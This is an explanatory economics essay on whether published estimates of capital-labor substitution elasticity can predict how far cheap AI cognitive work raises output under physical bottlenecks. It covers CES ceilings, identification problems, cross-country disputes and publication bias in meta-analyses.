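# Can past estimates of capital-labor substitution tell us whether AI will escape physical bottlenecks?

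## How the elasticity of substitution sets a limit on output

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. John Hicks introduced it in 1932 to study how income divides between workers and the owners of capital, and most of the evidence about it still concerns those two inputs. Economists now also use it to forecast the effects of artificial intelligence, which may soon supply some kinds of work in enormous quantities at very low cost while other kinds stay scarce. How much richer this makes the world depends largely on how well the plentiful kinds can substitute for the scarce ones. Nobody has measured this well for AI, so forecasters borrow estimates from past data, mostly on capital and labor, and it is far from clear that these apply to AI.

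In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) describes the iPhone as the product of a chain that runs from design through manufacturing, marketing and retail to customer management, where failure at any link can destroy much of the value. Suppose AI brings the cost of designing phones, planning their production and analyzing their sales close to zero. The company could then generate ten thousand candidate designs overnight, but cutting the tooling, building and drop-testing prototypes, running the factory and shipping the phones would cost as much as before. The company might save its designers' salaries, sell about as many phones as before, and gain little else. It might also gain a great deal, if unlimited design effort leads to phones with fewer parts, production lines with fewer machines, and simulations good enough to replace most of the drop tests.

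Cognitive input here means work that people or AI can do without acting on the physical world. Physical input means whatever cognitive work needs in order to have effects: manual labor, machines, robots, energy, materials, land and, in AI research, computing hardware.

The research group Epoch AI estimated how much US output would grow if AI took over all the work that people can do from home, which it put at 34% of job tasks, and digital workers then increased the supply of that work 100- to 1,000-fold. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work. With all other assumptions unchanged, output roughly doubles at an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10.

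### What the number measures

Economists write the elasticity of substitution as σ (sigma) and define it as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the relative price of those inputs changes by one percent. Let C stand for the cognitive input, P for the physical input, and w_C and w_P for their prices. Then

σ = − (% change in C/P) ÷ (% change in w_C/w_P)

The minus sign is there because firms use more of whatever gets cheaper.

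When an input becomes cheaper relative to another, relative spending on it falls if σ is below one and rises if σ is above one. Suppose cognitive work becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical work. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5% more of it per unit of physical input, but their relative spending on it falls by about 5% because each unit is 10% cheaper. If σ is 2, they use about 20% more and their relative spending on it rises by about 10%. If σ is exactly one, relative spending doesn't change. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. The fraction of income that goes to an input is its factor share, which shrinks when a gross complement becomes abundant and grows when a gross substitute does.

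Computers may be an example of an input whose share of income shrinks as it becomes more abundant. A chip today carries about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that the share of US private business income going to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, and they take this as a sign that computing and the rest of production are complements. The inference is plausible but not certain, because factor shares also move for reasons other than σ. The computer share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, when computers were also rapidly getting cheaper, presumably because businesses were finding new uses for them.

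To get from a response to prices to a forecast of output, one needs a production function, meaning a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The usual choice is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, which assumes that σ is the same at every input mix. With ρ as shorthand for (σ−1)/σ, it looks like this:

Y = (a·C^ρ + (1−a)·P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output. It is convenient to choose units in which C, P and Y all equal 1 today. In competitive markets, where each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the factor share of the cognitive input is

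a·C^ρ ÷ (a·C^ρ + (1−a)·P^ρ)

and with C and P both at 1 this comes to a. So a is simply the share of income that cognitive work earns at the start. The sign of ρ does most of the work in what follows: it is negative when σ is below one, zero when σ equals one, and positive when σ is above one.

### The output ceiling

Now let AI multiply C while P stays at 1. The case of σ = 0.5 is the easiest to follow, because ρ is then −1 and the formula shrinks to

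Y = 1 ÷ (a/C + (1−a))

If a is one half, a tenfold rise in C brings output to 1.82 and a thousandfold rise brings it to 1.998, but output never passes 2. Similarly, if the two legs of a journey take equal time, speeding up the first leg can't cut the total time by more than half.

The same thing happens for any σ below one. Because ρ is negative, C^ρ goes to zero as C grows, the cognitive term drops out of the formula, and only the physical term remains. Output tends to

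(1−a)^(σ/(σ−1))

The output ceiling is the highest output reachable when one input grows without limit and the other stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti build their model of automation on the many-task version of this result, in which even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite, and they call the remaining tasks weak links. As output nears the ceiling, nearly all income goes to the input that has not grown. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show that if natural resources such as land or minerals are fixed in supply and complement everything else, their share of income likewise rises toward one as machines multiply.

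When σ equals one, the CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = C^a · P^(1−a). Output then has no ceiling, but it grows slowly as the cognitive input C increases. If a is one half, for example, output rises with the square root of C. When σ is above one, C^ρ grows without bound, output eventually rises almost in proportion to C, and the economy could in principle produce with no physical input at all. That is hard to believe for phones, which is a reason to be careful about applying any σ above one to extreme input mixes.

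The table covers an economy in which cognitive and physical inputs each start with half of income, and it gives output as a multiple of today's.

| σ | Output ceiling | Output if cognitive input rises 10 times | Output if it rises 1,000 times | Cognitive share of income after the 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.3 | 1.35 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5% |
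| 0.9 | 512 | 2.9 | 17 | 32% |
| 1 | none | 3.2 | 32 | 50% |
| 1.25 | none | 3.6 | 96 | 80% |

When σ is below 0.5, its exact value hardly matters. A forecaster who uses 0.3 when the true value is 0.4 puts the ceiling at 1.35 instead of 1.59, and either way the forecast is a moderate, one-time gain from free cognitive labor. Between 0.7 and 1, the same error changes the forecast drastically. The ceiling is 5 at 0.7, 16 at 0.8, 512 at 0.9 and more than 500,000 at 0.95.

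However, an economy can have a very high ceiling on output and never come near it. At σ = 0.9, getting halfway to the ceiling would take a roughly seven-billion-fold increase in cognitive input. For any finite amount of AI, output rises smoothly with σ, including at σ = 1. A thousandfold increase in cognitive input multiplies output by 17 at σ = 0.9, by 32 at 1 and by 96 at 1.25. For a forecast over a few decades, it seems more useful to know whether σ is nearer 0.5 or 0.9, and how much AI will increase cognitive input, than to know whether σ is above or below one, which is often the central question in debates about AI and growth.

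The values vary much less in the tenfold column than in the thousandfold one, and smaller improvements produce even less variation. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculated the effect of smaller improvements for a person who can shift time between tasks that an AI speeds up and tasks that it does not. If the AI makes half of the work 1.1 times as fast, output rises by about 5% for every σ from 0 to 2. If it makes a tenth of the work five times as fast, output rises by 8.7% at σ = 0, 12% at 0.5, 17.5% at 1 and 40% at 2.

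### What else moves the ceiling

The ceiling also depends on the starting share a. Jones estimates that infinite software would make the United States only 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP. The ceiling formula gives that answer with a at 0.02 and σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.9 it would give 20%. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports another of Jones's illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. In the formula this corresponds to a σ of 0.2, which is very low. The 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti adopt would give 35%. Results like these depend substantially on σ, though they are sometimes quoted as if they followed from the size of the automated sector alone.

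The formula also assumes that the physical input stays fixed, which is too strict, since people who lose office jobs can take up other work. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) analyzes the opposite extreme, in which inputs can move freely between tasks. Its σ is a task elasticity, meaning the elasticity of substitution between the tasks that make up production. When AI makes all but a fraction f of tasks free, the economy moves all its inputs into the remaining tasks, and output multiplies by f^(1/(σ−1)). This is 1/f times the fixed-input ceiling. If a tenth of tasks are not automated and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold under the fixed-input formula. Every ceiling in the table above would double with mobile inputs.

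How much of this bonus an economy would get depends on how many displaced remote workers can move into physical jobs, as when an accountant becomes an electrician, and how soon. Epoch AI assumed that half of them would switch. In its cautious scenario, where a is 0.34 and σ is 0.5, output could rise to only about 1.5 times its current level if nobody switched. With the switchers, it would reach about 1.9 times, close to the doubling that Epoch AI reports.

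Firms can also increase physical input by building more machines. The CES function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output, so the ceiling rises in proportion to the physical input. Ten percent more factories, trucks and power stations, with ten percent more workers to run them, would raise the ceiling by ten percent. The ceiling therefore limits how far cheap cognitive work alone can raise output. Once the economy is close to it, output grows about as fast as physical inputs accumulate or improve. Capable robots would change this calculation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) stops its projections at 2030 largely because its model leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

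### Farming and cotton

Automation can shrink an industry's share of the economy or raise it. Epoch AI contrasts farming with the textile industry of the Industrial Revolution. Farming made up most of output in many pre-industrial societies. Machines and better methods then multiplied what a farm worker could grow, and farming's share of the US economy fell to 1 or 2%. People who could afford far more food ate only somewhat more and better, and spent the rest of the money on other things. In Britain, powered looms and spinning machines made cloth so cheap that people bought much more of it, total spending on it rose, and the industry grew into a large part of the economy. Spartacus Educational's *Cotton Industry*, a page on a popular history site, puts cotton at 4 to 5% of British national income by 1802 and about 8% by 1812, and at more than half the value of home-produced exports by 1830.

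Whether cognitive work will go the way of wheat or of cotton depends roughly on its σ. Epoch AI treats food as the pessimistic case, since it finds it hard to believe that thinking could be less replaceable than food. Studies often set σ between food and other goods at around 0.5. Epoch AI may be right, but its argument uses what consumers want to infer what producers need, and a factory may find it harder to do without a test bench than a consumer does to go without more food.

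Neither history gives a clean measurement of σ. Farming shrank partly because people spend a smaller share of each extra dollar on food as they get richer, whatever food costs. A CES function leaves this out. British mills could sell to the rest of the world, which made demand for their cloth far more responsive to price than demand in Britain alone would have been. If every country automates its office work at about the same time, none will have a foreign market like this.

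*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) follows the US textile, steel and car industries over two centuries and finds that automation at first raised employment, because demand was highly elastic (buyers responded to lower prices by buying much more), and later reduced it, because demand became satiated. The elasticity of demand for an industry's product is not quite the same as σ between that industry and the others, but the two are nearly equal for a small industry. An economist who estimated the demand elasticity from the first decades of mechanized cloth and used it to project the next hundred years would have got the sign of the effect on jobs wrong, even if the estimate was accurate for those first decades.

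### From old data to a forecast

Forecasts of what AI will do to growth rest on borrowed values of σ, including the most recent ones. Korinek and colleagues separate cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, from all the others, and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, a value that goes back to one estimate across three broad groups of occupations. More often the loan comes from the much larger literature on capital and labor. To get from there to a row of the table, a forecaster has to do all of the following:

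1. Find an estimate of σ from data in which input prices and input use both changed, and trust that the changes in price caused the changes in use.
2. Choose one value, or an average, from many published estimates that disagree, knowing that researchers and journals may have reported some results more readily than others.
3. Carry the value from the plants or industries that supplied the data to the whole economy.
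4. Assume that a σ estimated over certain years, in a certain era, will hold over the period of the forecast.
5. Assume that automation itself leaves σ alone, although the point of AI is to change which tasks machines can do.
6. Put cognitive and physical inputs in the places that capital and labor occupied.
7. Insert the number in a CES function and raise the cognitive input a hundredfold or a thousandfold, to input mixes that no economy has ever had.

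## How economists estimate the elasticity from capital and labor data

Economists usually estimate σ between capital and labor with a regression. For a country, an industry or a set of plants, they collect data on the quantity of capital K, the quantity of labor L, the wage w, and the rental price of capital r (the cost of using a machine or a building for a year). The regression estimates how the ratio of capital to labor changes when the wage changes relative to the rental price.

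Labor is easier to measure than capital because payrolls record hours and pay. Lathes and office buildings have no common physical unit, so statisticians measure capital in money: they add up what firms have spent on it over the years, correct for inflation and subtract wear. Most firms own their machines instead of renting them, so economists have to work out what the rent would be. Eden and Gaggl (2019), in *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share*, use a simple formula, the purchase price times the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate. A $10,000 machine that loses 10% of its value each year costs $1,500 a year to use when the interest rate is 5%.

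How capital is measured can determine the estimate of σ. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty put σ at 1.3 to 1.6, because capital's share of income and the capital-output ratio in rich countries both fell between 1910 and 1950 and rose after 1980. He measured capital by the market value of wealth, so a rise in house prices counted as more capital. In *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, Raval (2019) removed capital gains from the figures for France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and the fall and rise in the capital-output ratio disappeared in all four.

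### The estimating equations

To get from these data to σ, economists assume constant returns to scale and competitive markets, in which firms use each input until its marginal product equals its price. They also add two terms to the CES function of the previous section:

Y = (a·(A_K·K)^ρ + (1−a)·(A_L·L)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on capital, and ρ is again (σ−1)/σ. A_K and A_L stand for factor-augmenting technical change, meaning progress that acts as if there were more of one input. A 2% rise in A_L has the same effect on output as 2% more workers. Setting each marginal product equal to its price, dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms gives the combined first-order condition:

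log(K/L) = σ·log(a/(1−a)) + σ·log(w/r) + (σ−1)·log(A_K/A_L)

The left side is capital per worker. The first term on the right is a constant, and the second is the response to prices, whose coefficient, σ, is the number the economist wants to estimate. The last term is the bias of technical change, meaning how much more one input's productivity has grown than the other's. Suppose σ is below one and workers become more productive while machines do not. Ten workers who can now do the work of eleven need more machines to keep them busy, so firms use more capital per worker even if prices haven't changed. If σ were above one, firms would use the more productive workers in place of some machines, and capital per worker would fall.

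Many studies use only one of the two conditions. With p for the price of output, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, a survey of 121 studies, write them in a form close to this:

log(Y/K) = σ·log(1/a) + σ·log(r/p) + (1−σ)·log(A_K)

log(Y/L) = σ·log(1/(1−a)) + σ·log(w/p) + (1−σ)·log(A_L)

Estimating the capital equation requires a rental price, which has to be constructed, while the labor equation requires only wages, which are easier to find. Each equation contains only one kind of technical change, but each relies more heavily on the assumption of competition than their ratio does. If firms charge a markup over cost, the markup enters both equations and cancels only when one is divided by the other.

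Another approach is to estimate the production function and both conditions together, with the same σ in all three. *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US* (Klump, McAdam and Willman, 2004) gave an early version of this system approach. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2010) tested it on simulated data and found that it recovers σ and the bias of technical change better than single equations do, especially after normalization.

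Normalization means measuring every series relative to a baseline, often the sample average, as the previous section did with today's inputs and output. The parameter a is then an income share, which economists can read off the data instead of estimating it together with σ. Without a baseline, a depends on the units of measurement and on σ itself.

### Why steady growth is compatible with any σ

Economists can observe or construct K, L, w and r, but not A_K/A_L. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products alone cannot separate σ from the bias of technical change. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare the problem to estimating a demand curve from a list of prices and quantities sold,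 which doesn't show whether buyers responded to a price or their tastes changed.

Suppose that capital per worker grows 2% a year, that wages also grow 2% a year relative to the rental price, and that labor-augmenting progress runs 2 percentage points a year ahead of capital-augmenting progress. In growth rates, the combined condition becomes

2 = σ·2 + (σ−1)·(−2) = 2σ − 2σ + 2 = 2

and σ drops out. The equation holds whatever σ is. All that changes is how the 2% growth in capital per worker divides between prices and technology:

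| Assumed σ | Growth in capital per worker due to prices | Growth due to technical change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 3% | −1% | 2% |

In this economy the capital and labor shares of income never change, because changes in capital per worker offset changes in capital's relative price. The United States looked roughly like this for much of the twentieth century, so the well-known stability of its factor shares is consistent with any elasticity.

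Data from unsteady growth do not identify σ much better. If capital per worker grows 3% a year while w/r grows 2%, capital's share of income rises, so σ cannot be exactly one. But these growth rates fit both a σ of 1.5 with no technical bias and a σ of 0.5 with labor-augmenting progress 4 percentage points a year faster than capital-augmenting progress.

Economists therefore have to assume something about technology. According to *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018), most of the literature has assumed that progress is neutral, so that A_K/A_L stays constant and the last term disappears. In the steady economy above, that assumption gives σ = 1 whatever its true value. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, also found in simulations that the assumption biases estimates toward one. They note that Pol Antràs used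 this argument in 2004 to explain why a widely cited study of US manufacturing by Ernst Berndt had estimated σ to be one.

The size of the error depends on how much technology changes when prices change. If A_L/A_K tends to rise by β% when w/r rises by 1%, a regression that leaves out technology gives, on average, σ + (1−σ)β. With a true σ of 0.4 and β of 0.5, the estimate is 0.7. Over decades β is probably positive, because labor-augmenting progress raises wages as capital accumulates, and high wages encourage firms to look for ways to save labor. If β is between zero and one, the estimate falls between the true value and one. If β is above one, the estimate can fall on the opposite side of one from the true value.

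The labor condition has the same weakness. When output per worker, real wages and A_L all grow at the same rate, leaving out A_L again gives an estimated elasticity of one. This may partly explain why the estimates in Gechert and colleagues' survey average about 0.4 from the capital condition and twice that from the labor condition.

Raval ran the combined regression on US manufacturing data for 1970 to 2010. Assuming neutral progress, he estimated σ at 1.9. The estimate fell to 0.56 when he added a time trend, which allows technical change to favor one input at a constant rate, and was 0.69 when he let that rate vary over time. If half of income goes to each input at the start, the ceiling formula caps output at 2.4 times its current level for a σ of 0.56 and 4.7 times for 0.69, and gives no cap for 1.9.

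The neutral estimate is the least believable of the three because it assumes that forty years of computers and industrial robots left the relative productivity of workers and machines unchanged. The other two have problems too. The 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from 0.05 to 1.07, because little variation remains for estimating σ once the trend has absorbed the long-run movement in prices. As Grossman and Oberfield point out, the trend also leaves the identification problem unsolved. It replaces the assumption that technology never favors one input with the assumption that it does so smoothly, which nobody can test without already knowing σ. Systems of equations need a similar assumption. Leon-Ledesma and colleagues show in simulations that their method finds the right σ when progress follows the path they specify, but simulations can't show that actual progress followed it.

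To estimate σ, economists look for price changes that technology did not cause. A frost in Brazil, for example, helps them estimate demand for coffee because it raises the price without changing anyone's taste for coffee. For σ, they need something that raises wages in one place but not another without changing which machines firms can buy. Studies of individual plants have found such cases, and their estimates are mostly around 0.5 or lower. Forecasters need estimates for whole economies, but such cases are rare at that level.

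### The dispute over falling investment prices

In one of the best-known economy-wide estimates, *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013) used differences between countries. They found that labor's share of corporate income had fallen by about 5 percentage points worldwide in 35 years. Since 1975, the price of investment goods had fallen by about 25% relative to the price of consumption goods, largely because computing got cheaper. If σ is above one, cheaper capital leads firms to replace so much labor that labor's share falls.

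They measured the trend in each variable for every country with at least 15 years of data, 59 countries in all, and asked whether labor's share had fallen more where investment goods had become cheaper faster. Their estimating equation comes from the capital condition. With s for labor's share, it is approximately

(change in s) ÷ (1−s) = constant + (σ−1) × (% change in investment price)

The constant absorbs changes common to all countries, so the estimate does not depend on the worldwide decline in labor's share that it is used to explain. The preferred value of σ was about 1.25. If labor's share starts at 60%, a 25% fall in the investment price then lowers the share by 0.4 × 0.25 × 25, or 2.5 percentage points, which is half of the observed decline.

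The regression uses the investment price in place of the rental price that appears in the theory. The two move together in a steady state, in which interest rates are constant and the economy has finished adjusting. Glover and Short (2019) argue in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?* that these countries were still adjusting. When investment goods get cheaper, an economy builds up capital over many years and consumption grows along the way. In the standard growth model, growing consumption goes with higher interest rates, so the rental price falls later than the investment price. If the data start several years into this process, the investment price has nearly stopped falling while the labor share is still changing, so the regression overestimates how strongly firms respond to prices.

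Glover and Short added consumption growth to the measure of the rental price and reran the analysis on the same data. With the original sample and statistical method, the average estimate fell from 1.26 to 1.11. The original method gives little or no weight to outlying countries, such as Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Niger. Replacing it with a standard instrumental-variables regression lowered the average to 1.07. Reducing the minimum data requirement from 15 years per country to 10 lowered it to 0.97, and none of the estimates in that average differs significantly from one.

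The omitted interest rate explains less of this than the argument might suggest. By Glover and Short's formula, leaving it out pushes the estimate of σ further from one, whether the true value is above or below one. The omission could therefore turn a true value of 1.1 into an estimate of 1.25, but it could not turn 0.5 into 1.25. The sample seems to matter at least as much, since the original method, with the interest rate still left out, gives about 1.01 when countries with shorter records are included.

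However, 0.97 isn't a precise measurement either. This regression gives a σ of one when trends in investment prices and labor shares are unrelated across countries, and they are nearly unrelated. In Glover and Short's full sample, the correlation between the two trends is −0.14 with one source of price data and zero with the other. Glover and Short acknowledge that errors in measuring prices also push the estimate toward one. An estimate near one could therefore mean that the true value is near one or that the data are too noisy to reveal it. Still, the cross-country evidence seems to give little support to 1.25. In the earlier table, a thousandfold rise in cognitive input multiplies output by 96 at that value, compared with about 26 at 0.97.

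Karabarbounis and Neiman anticipated some other criticisms. Allowing for markups, which they estimated from investment data, barely changed their estimate of σ. They also considered whether capital-augmenting progress had been faster where investment goods got cheaper, and calculated that this would lower their estimate from 1.25 to about 1.20. If the true σ were below one, that pattern would push the estimate further below one.

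Other influences are harder to rule out. Raval notes that most countries import nearly all their capital goods, so their price may have fallen fastest where trade was opening up, and that trade can lower labor's share in other ways, such as by moving labor-intensive production abroad. Grossman and Oberfield add that cheaper capital may lead people to acquire more skills, which would also change how income is divided between capital and labor.

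Eden and Gaggl accept the correlation but interpret it differently. They found that the price of the capital stock as a whole has hardly changed relative to output since the 1970s, while the price of information and communication technology has fallen steeply. Countries that invested more in this technology had larger falls in both their average investment price and labor's share. In their view, the correlation measures how well computers substitute for labor, and σ for capital as a whole can still be well below one.

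### The accounting identity

A more radical objection is that many of these regressions don't measure technology at all. Henry Phelps Brown raised it in 1957, and Herbert Simon, Paul Samuelson and Anwar Shaikh later developed it. Felipe, McCombie and Mehta (2024), in *The Estimation of Production Functions with Monetary Values*, set out a recent version. A production function relates physical quantities, such as phones to machines and hours. Because those data rarely exist, economists use value added, the money a firm earns after paying for materials. In the accounts, value added always equals wages plus profits:

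V = wL + rK

where r is now the profit earned per dollar of capital. If the shares of wages and profits are similar across firms, algebra turns this into

V ≈ constant × r^a × w^(1−a) × K^a × L^(1−a)

with a equal to the profit share. If wages and profit rates also vary little between firms, the terms in r and w are nearly constant, and what remains looks like a Cobb-Douglas production function, which has a σ of one. The fit will be excellent, and the exponents will match the factor shares, whatever goes on in the factories.

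Felipe and colleagues checked this by simulating firms with a known physical technology, converting output and capital into money, and running the usual regressions. The estimates were likely to be closer to the factor shares than to the true parameters. When they simulated firms with no common production function, the estimates again moved toward the factor shares as wages and profit rates varied less. The problem disappeared when the regressions used physical quantities.

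The usual reply is that matching the factor shares is a success. Robert Solow wrote in 1974 that a production function works if it fits input and output data without using the shares and its marginal products then match them. This is a good test for physical data. In money data, value added equals wages plus profits by definition, which makes a match likely in advance, so passing the test means little.

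The accounting identity that links capital, labor and their incomes doesn't determine estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. By definition, the capital-labor ratio K/L equals the ratio of capital income to labor income, rK/wL, multiplied by the ratio of the wage to the rental price of capital, w/r. Regressing the log of K/L on the log of w/r therefore gives one plus the response of relative incomes to relative prices, and the identity doesn't fix that response. If relative incomes never responded, every such regression would give exactly one, yet most published estimates are lower. Economists can also calculate the rental price from interest rates and depreciation instead of dividing profits by capital, and then wages and rents need not add up to value added.

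So the objection is strongest against production functions fitted directly to data measured in money, and against estimates near one, because the identity alone would produce such estimates when income shares are stable. It applies much less to an estimate of 0.5 that comes from an outside change in wages. It still applies to some extent, because firms that pay more for identical machines appear to have more capital, and Felipe and colleagues doubt that economists can often find wage changes unrelated to such differences.

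### What a good estimate measures

The most convincing estimates compare similar factories in places with different wages. For example, wages might be 10% higher in one of two towns because it is a less pleasant place to live. Factories in both towns can buy the same machines at the same price, and the one in the higher-wage town uses 5% more capital per worker. That gives a σ of 0.5. The comparison is convincing because the wage difference has nothing to do with technology and has lasted long enough for the factories to adjust.

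Even so, this σ is a local estimate of how firms respond to modest price differences, at input mixes close to those already in use, when they choose among existing techniques. σ could be quite different at a wage ten times higher, or after the invention of a machine that neither factory can yet buy, and the comparison would still be valid.

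## The effect of publication bias and method on the estimates

Few forecasters rely on a single comparison of factories. Most use a value of σ that seems typical of the literature, but Gechert and colleagues conclude that a researcher could find some support in the literature for any value between 0 and 1.5. Their survey is a meta-analysis, a statistical study whose data are the results of other studies. To their knowledge, it was the largest in economics when they wrote it.

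They searched Google Scholar, examined the first 500 results, followed up the reference lists, and ended the search on August 1, 2018. They kept published studies that gave a standard error for each estimate, or enough information to calculate one. A standard error measures roughly how far chance alone would typically push an estimate from the truth. The final dataset has 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, covering six decades and more than 100 countries. They recorded 71 features of each estimate's data, method and publication.

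The average estimate is 0.9 if studies are weighted equally and 0.8 if estimates are weighted equally. About three quarters of the estimates are between 0 and 1, 21% are above 1, and 4% are negative. At first sight, this looks like decent support for the Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is exactly one.

### Why the published average is too high

Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and the data are poor, so that unbiased estimates range from −0.5 to 1.5. A researcher who gets −0.3 will suspect a mistake, because a negative σ makes no economic sense, and will try another specification. A researcher who gets 1.3 has no similar reason to doubt the result, although it is just as far from the truth. Both act sensibly, and the first one's paper may well improve. But because only the lowest estimates are discarded, the average published estimate is too high. Editors and referees who prefer clear results make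 the problem worse.

Meta-analysts look for this kind of publication bias with a funnel plot. Each dot is an estimate, with its value on the horizontal axis and its precision (one divided by the standard error) on the vertical axis. Without publication bias, precise estimates should cluster at the top and imprecise ones should spread evenly to both sides below, like an upside-down funnel. Gechert and colleagues' plot is missing much of its lower left side, where imprecise estimates near or below zero should be.

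A regression turns the picture into a number:

estimate = σ₀ + γ × standard error

If there is no selective reporting, γ should be about zero, because the size of an estimate should be unrelated to its standard error. Selective reporting makes γ positive, since noisier studies then report larger estimates. The intercept σ₀ is the expected estimate from a study with no noise. Gechert and colleagues found a γ of 0.88 and a σ₀ of 0.49, which imply that a study with a standard error of 0.1 reports a σ of about 0.58 on average, and one with a standard error of 0.5 reports about 0.93. Four other versions of the regression, which weight the studies differently or compare estimates only within or only between studies, put σ₀ between 0.48 and 0.54.

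They also tested the method on simulated data. They took one estimate by Antràs, 0.55, as the truth and re-estimated it 500 times with random noise added to his data. The estimates averaged 0.53. After they discarded 80% of the results that were negative or not statistically significant, the average rose to 0.74, but the regression recovered 0.52 from the remaining results. The real funnel is even more lopsided than the simulated one.

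The results near the threshold for statistical significance offer more direct evidence. Researchers usually call an estimate significant when it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. That cutoff has no economic meaning, so about as many estimates should fall just above it as just below. In the narrowest band that Gechert and colleagues examined, from 1.935 to 1.985, they counted 30 above and 9 below. The jump at zero is much larger. They also found signs that researchers favor estimates statistically consistent with a σ of one over those significantly below it, but this rests on a dozen estimates at most.

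### Whether the correction can be trusted

The regression assumes that selection grows in a straight line with the standard error, which may be wrong. Gechert and colleagues therefore tried four methods that drop this assumption:

- Bom and Rachinger's method, which looks for a level of precision above which selection is unlikely, gives 0.52.
- Furukawa's method, which uses only the most precise studies, gives 0.55, with a large standard error of 0.21.
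- Ioannidis and colleagues' method, which uses only estimates with enough statistical power to detect an effect, gives 0.50.
- Andrews and Kasy's method, which estimates how likely each kind of result is to be published, gives 0.43. It implies that positive estimates are about six times as likely to appear as negative ones.

A more serious worry is that researchers partly choose their standard errors. *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* (Irsova, Bom and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of data on the same children over several years. The observations are not independent, and the standard error depends on whether the researcher groups them by child, class or school. If researchers reach significance by shrinking their standard errors, small estimates will look precise. The funnel plot will then be lopsided even though the average published estimate is correct,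 and the usual corrections will push the average too low. In some of the paper's simulations, a plain average did better than these corrections.

If that fully explained the capital-labor estimates, the true elasticity would be nearer 0.9 than 0.5. It probably doesn't, because the funnel plot lacks negative estimates, and changing the standard error can't make a negative estimate positive. In the more realistic simulations, where researchers change the whole model and so move the estimate and its standard error together, the usual corrections gave estimates that were too high.

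Irsova and colleagues recommend replacing the reported precision with the part of it that sample size can predict, since researchers can change a formula more easily than they can collect more data. Gechert and colleagues had already used sample size in a similar way, as an instrumental variable, and got a corrected mean of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.47). Another method, which relies on the distribution of significance levels, gave 0.42 (interval 0.01 to 0.74).

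The 0.28 estimate is valid only if sample size has little to do with method, as Gechert and colleagues argue. But a study of one country's national accounts may have fifty annual observations, while a study of factories may have thousands, and the two differ in much more than sample size. Method could therefore explain some of the drop from 0.5 to 0.28. The safest conclusion seems to be that selective reporting has inflated the average by a lot and that the corrected mean is about 0.4 to 0.55.

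### Bias and choice in the step from 0.5 to 0.3

The second step, from 0.5 to 0.3, depends on which studies one prefers. Gechert and colleagues regressed the estimates on their standard errors and 49 features of the studies. Since nobody knows which features belong in the regression, they averaged the results from many combinations, giving more weight to those that fit better. The standard error remained the best predictor, although its coefficient fell from 0.88 to 0.61. The table gives some of the other effects, each with all other features held constant.

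| Feature of the study | Effect on the estimate of σ | Bias or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the labor condition instead of the capital condition | +0.28 | Bias in at least one of them, since both contain the same σ |
| Uses a linear approximation of the production function | +0.24 | Bias toward one, the value around which the approximation is built |
| Normalizes the production function | −0.28 | Mostly removes a bias |
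| Compares industries instead of countries or states | −0.19 | Partly bias, partly a different quantity |
| Measures the short run instead of the long run | −0.38 | A different quantity |
| Lets technical change favor one input | About 0 | Disputed |

Preferring comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and studies that use the capital condition to those that ignore it, is enough to lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.3. Gechert and colleagues also built a "synthetic study", choosing what they considered best practice for every feature on which they had an opinion, including recent data, large samples and publication in a leading journal. The result was again 0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.60.

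Comparing industries may be better than comparing countries because rich countries differ from poor ones in technology and prices as well as wages, so the estimated substitution between countries may partly reflect these other differences. But a forecaster who wants σ for a whole economy may want to keep the estimates for whole economies. Reversing only the preference for industry estimates raises the synthetic estimate to 0.50, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.81.

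The preference for the capital condition is also open to challenge. The labor condition tends to give estimates that are too close to one when researchers leave out labor-augmenting progress, as the previous section explained. But the capital condition depends on a constructed rental price. Because that price is on the right-hand side of the regression, errors in it pull the estimated coefficient, σ, toward zero. So the labor estimates may be too high and the capital estimates too low, with the true value between them. Studies that used instrumental variables, which can remove this bias, reported about the same σ as studies that did not, which weakens the objection. However, an instrument built from the same flawed price series wouldn't remove the bias.

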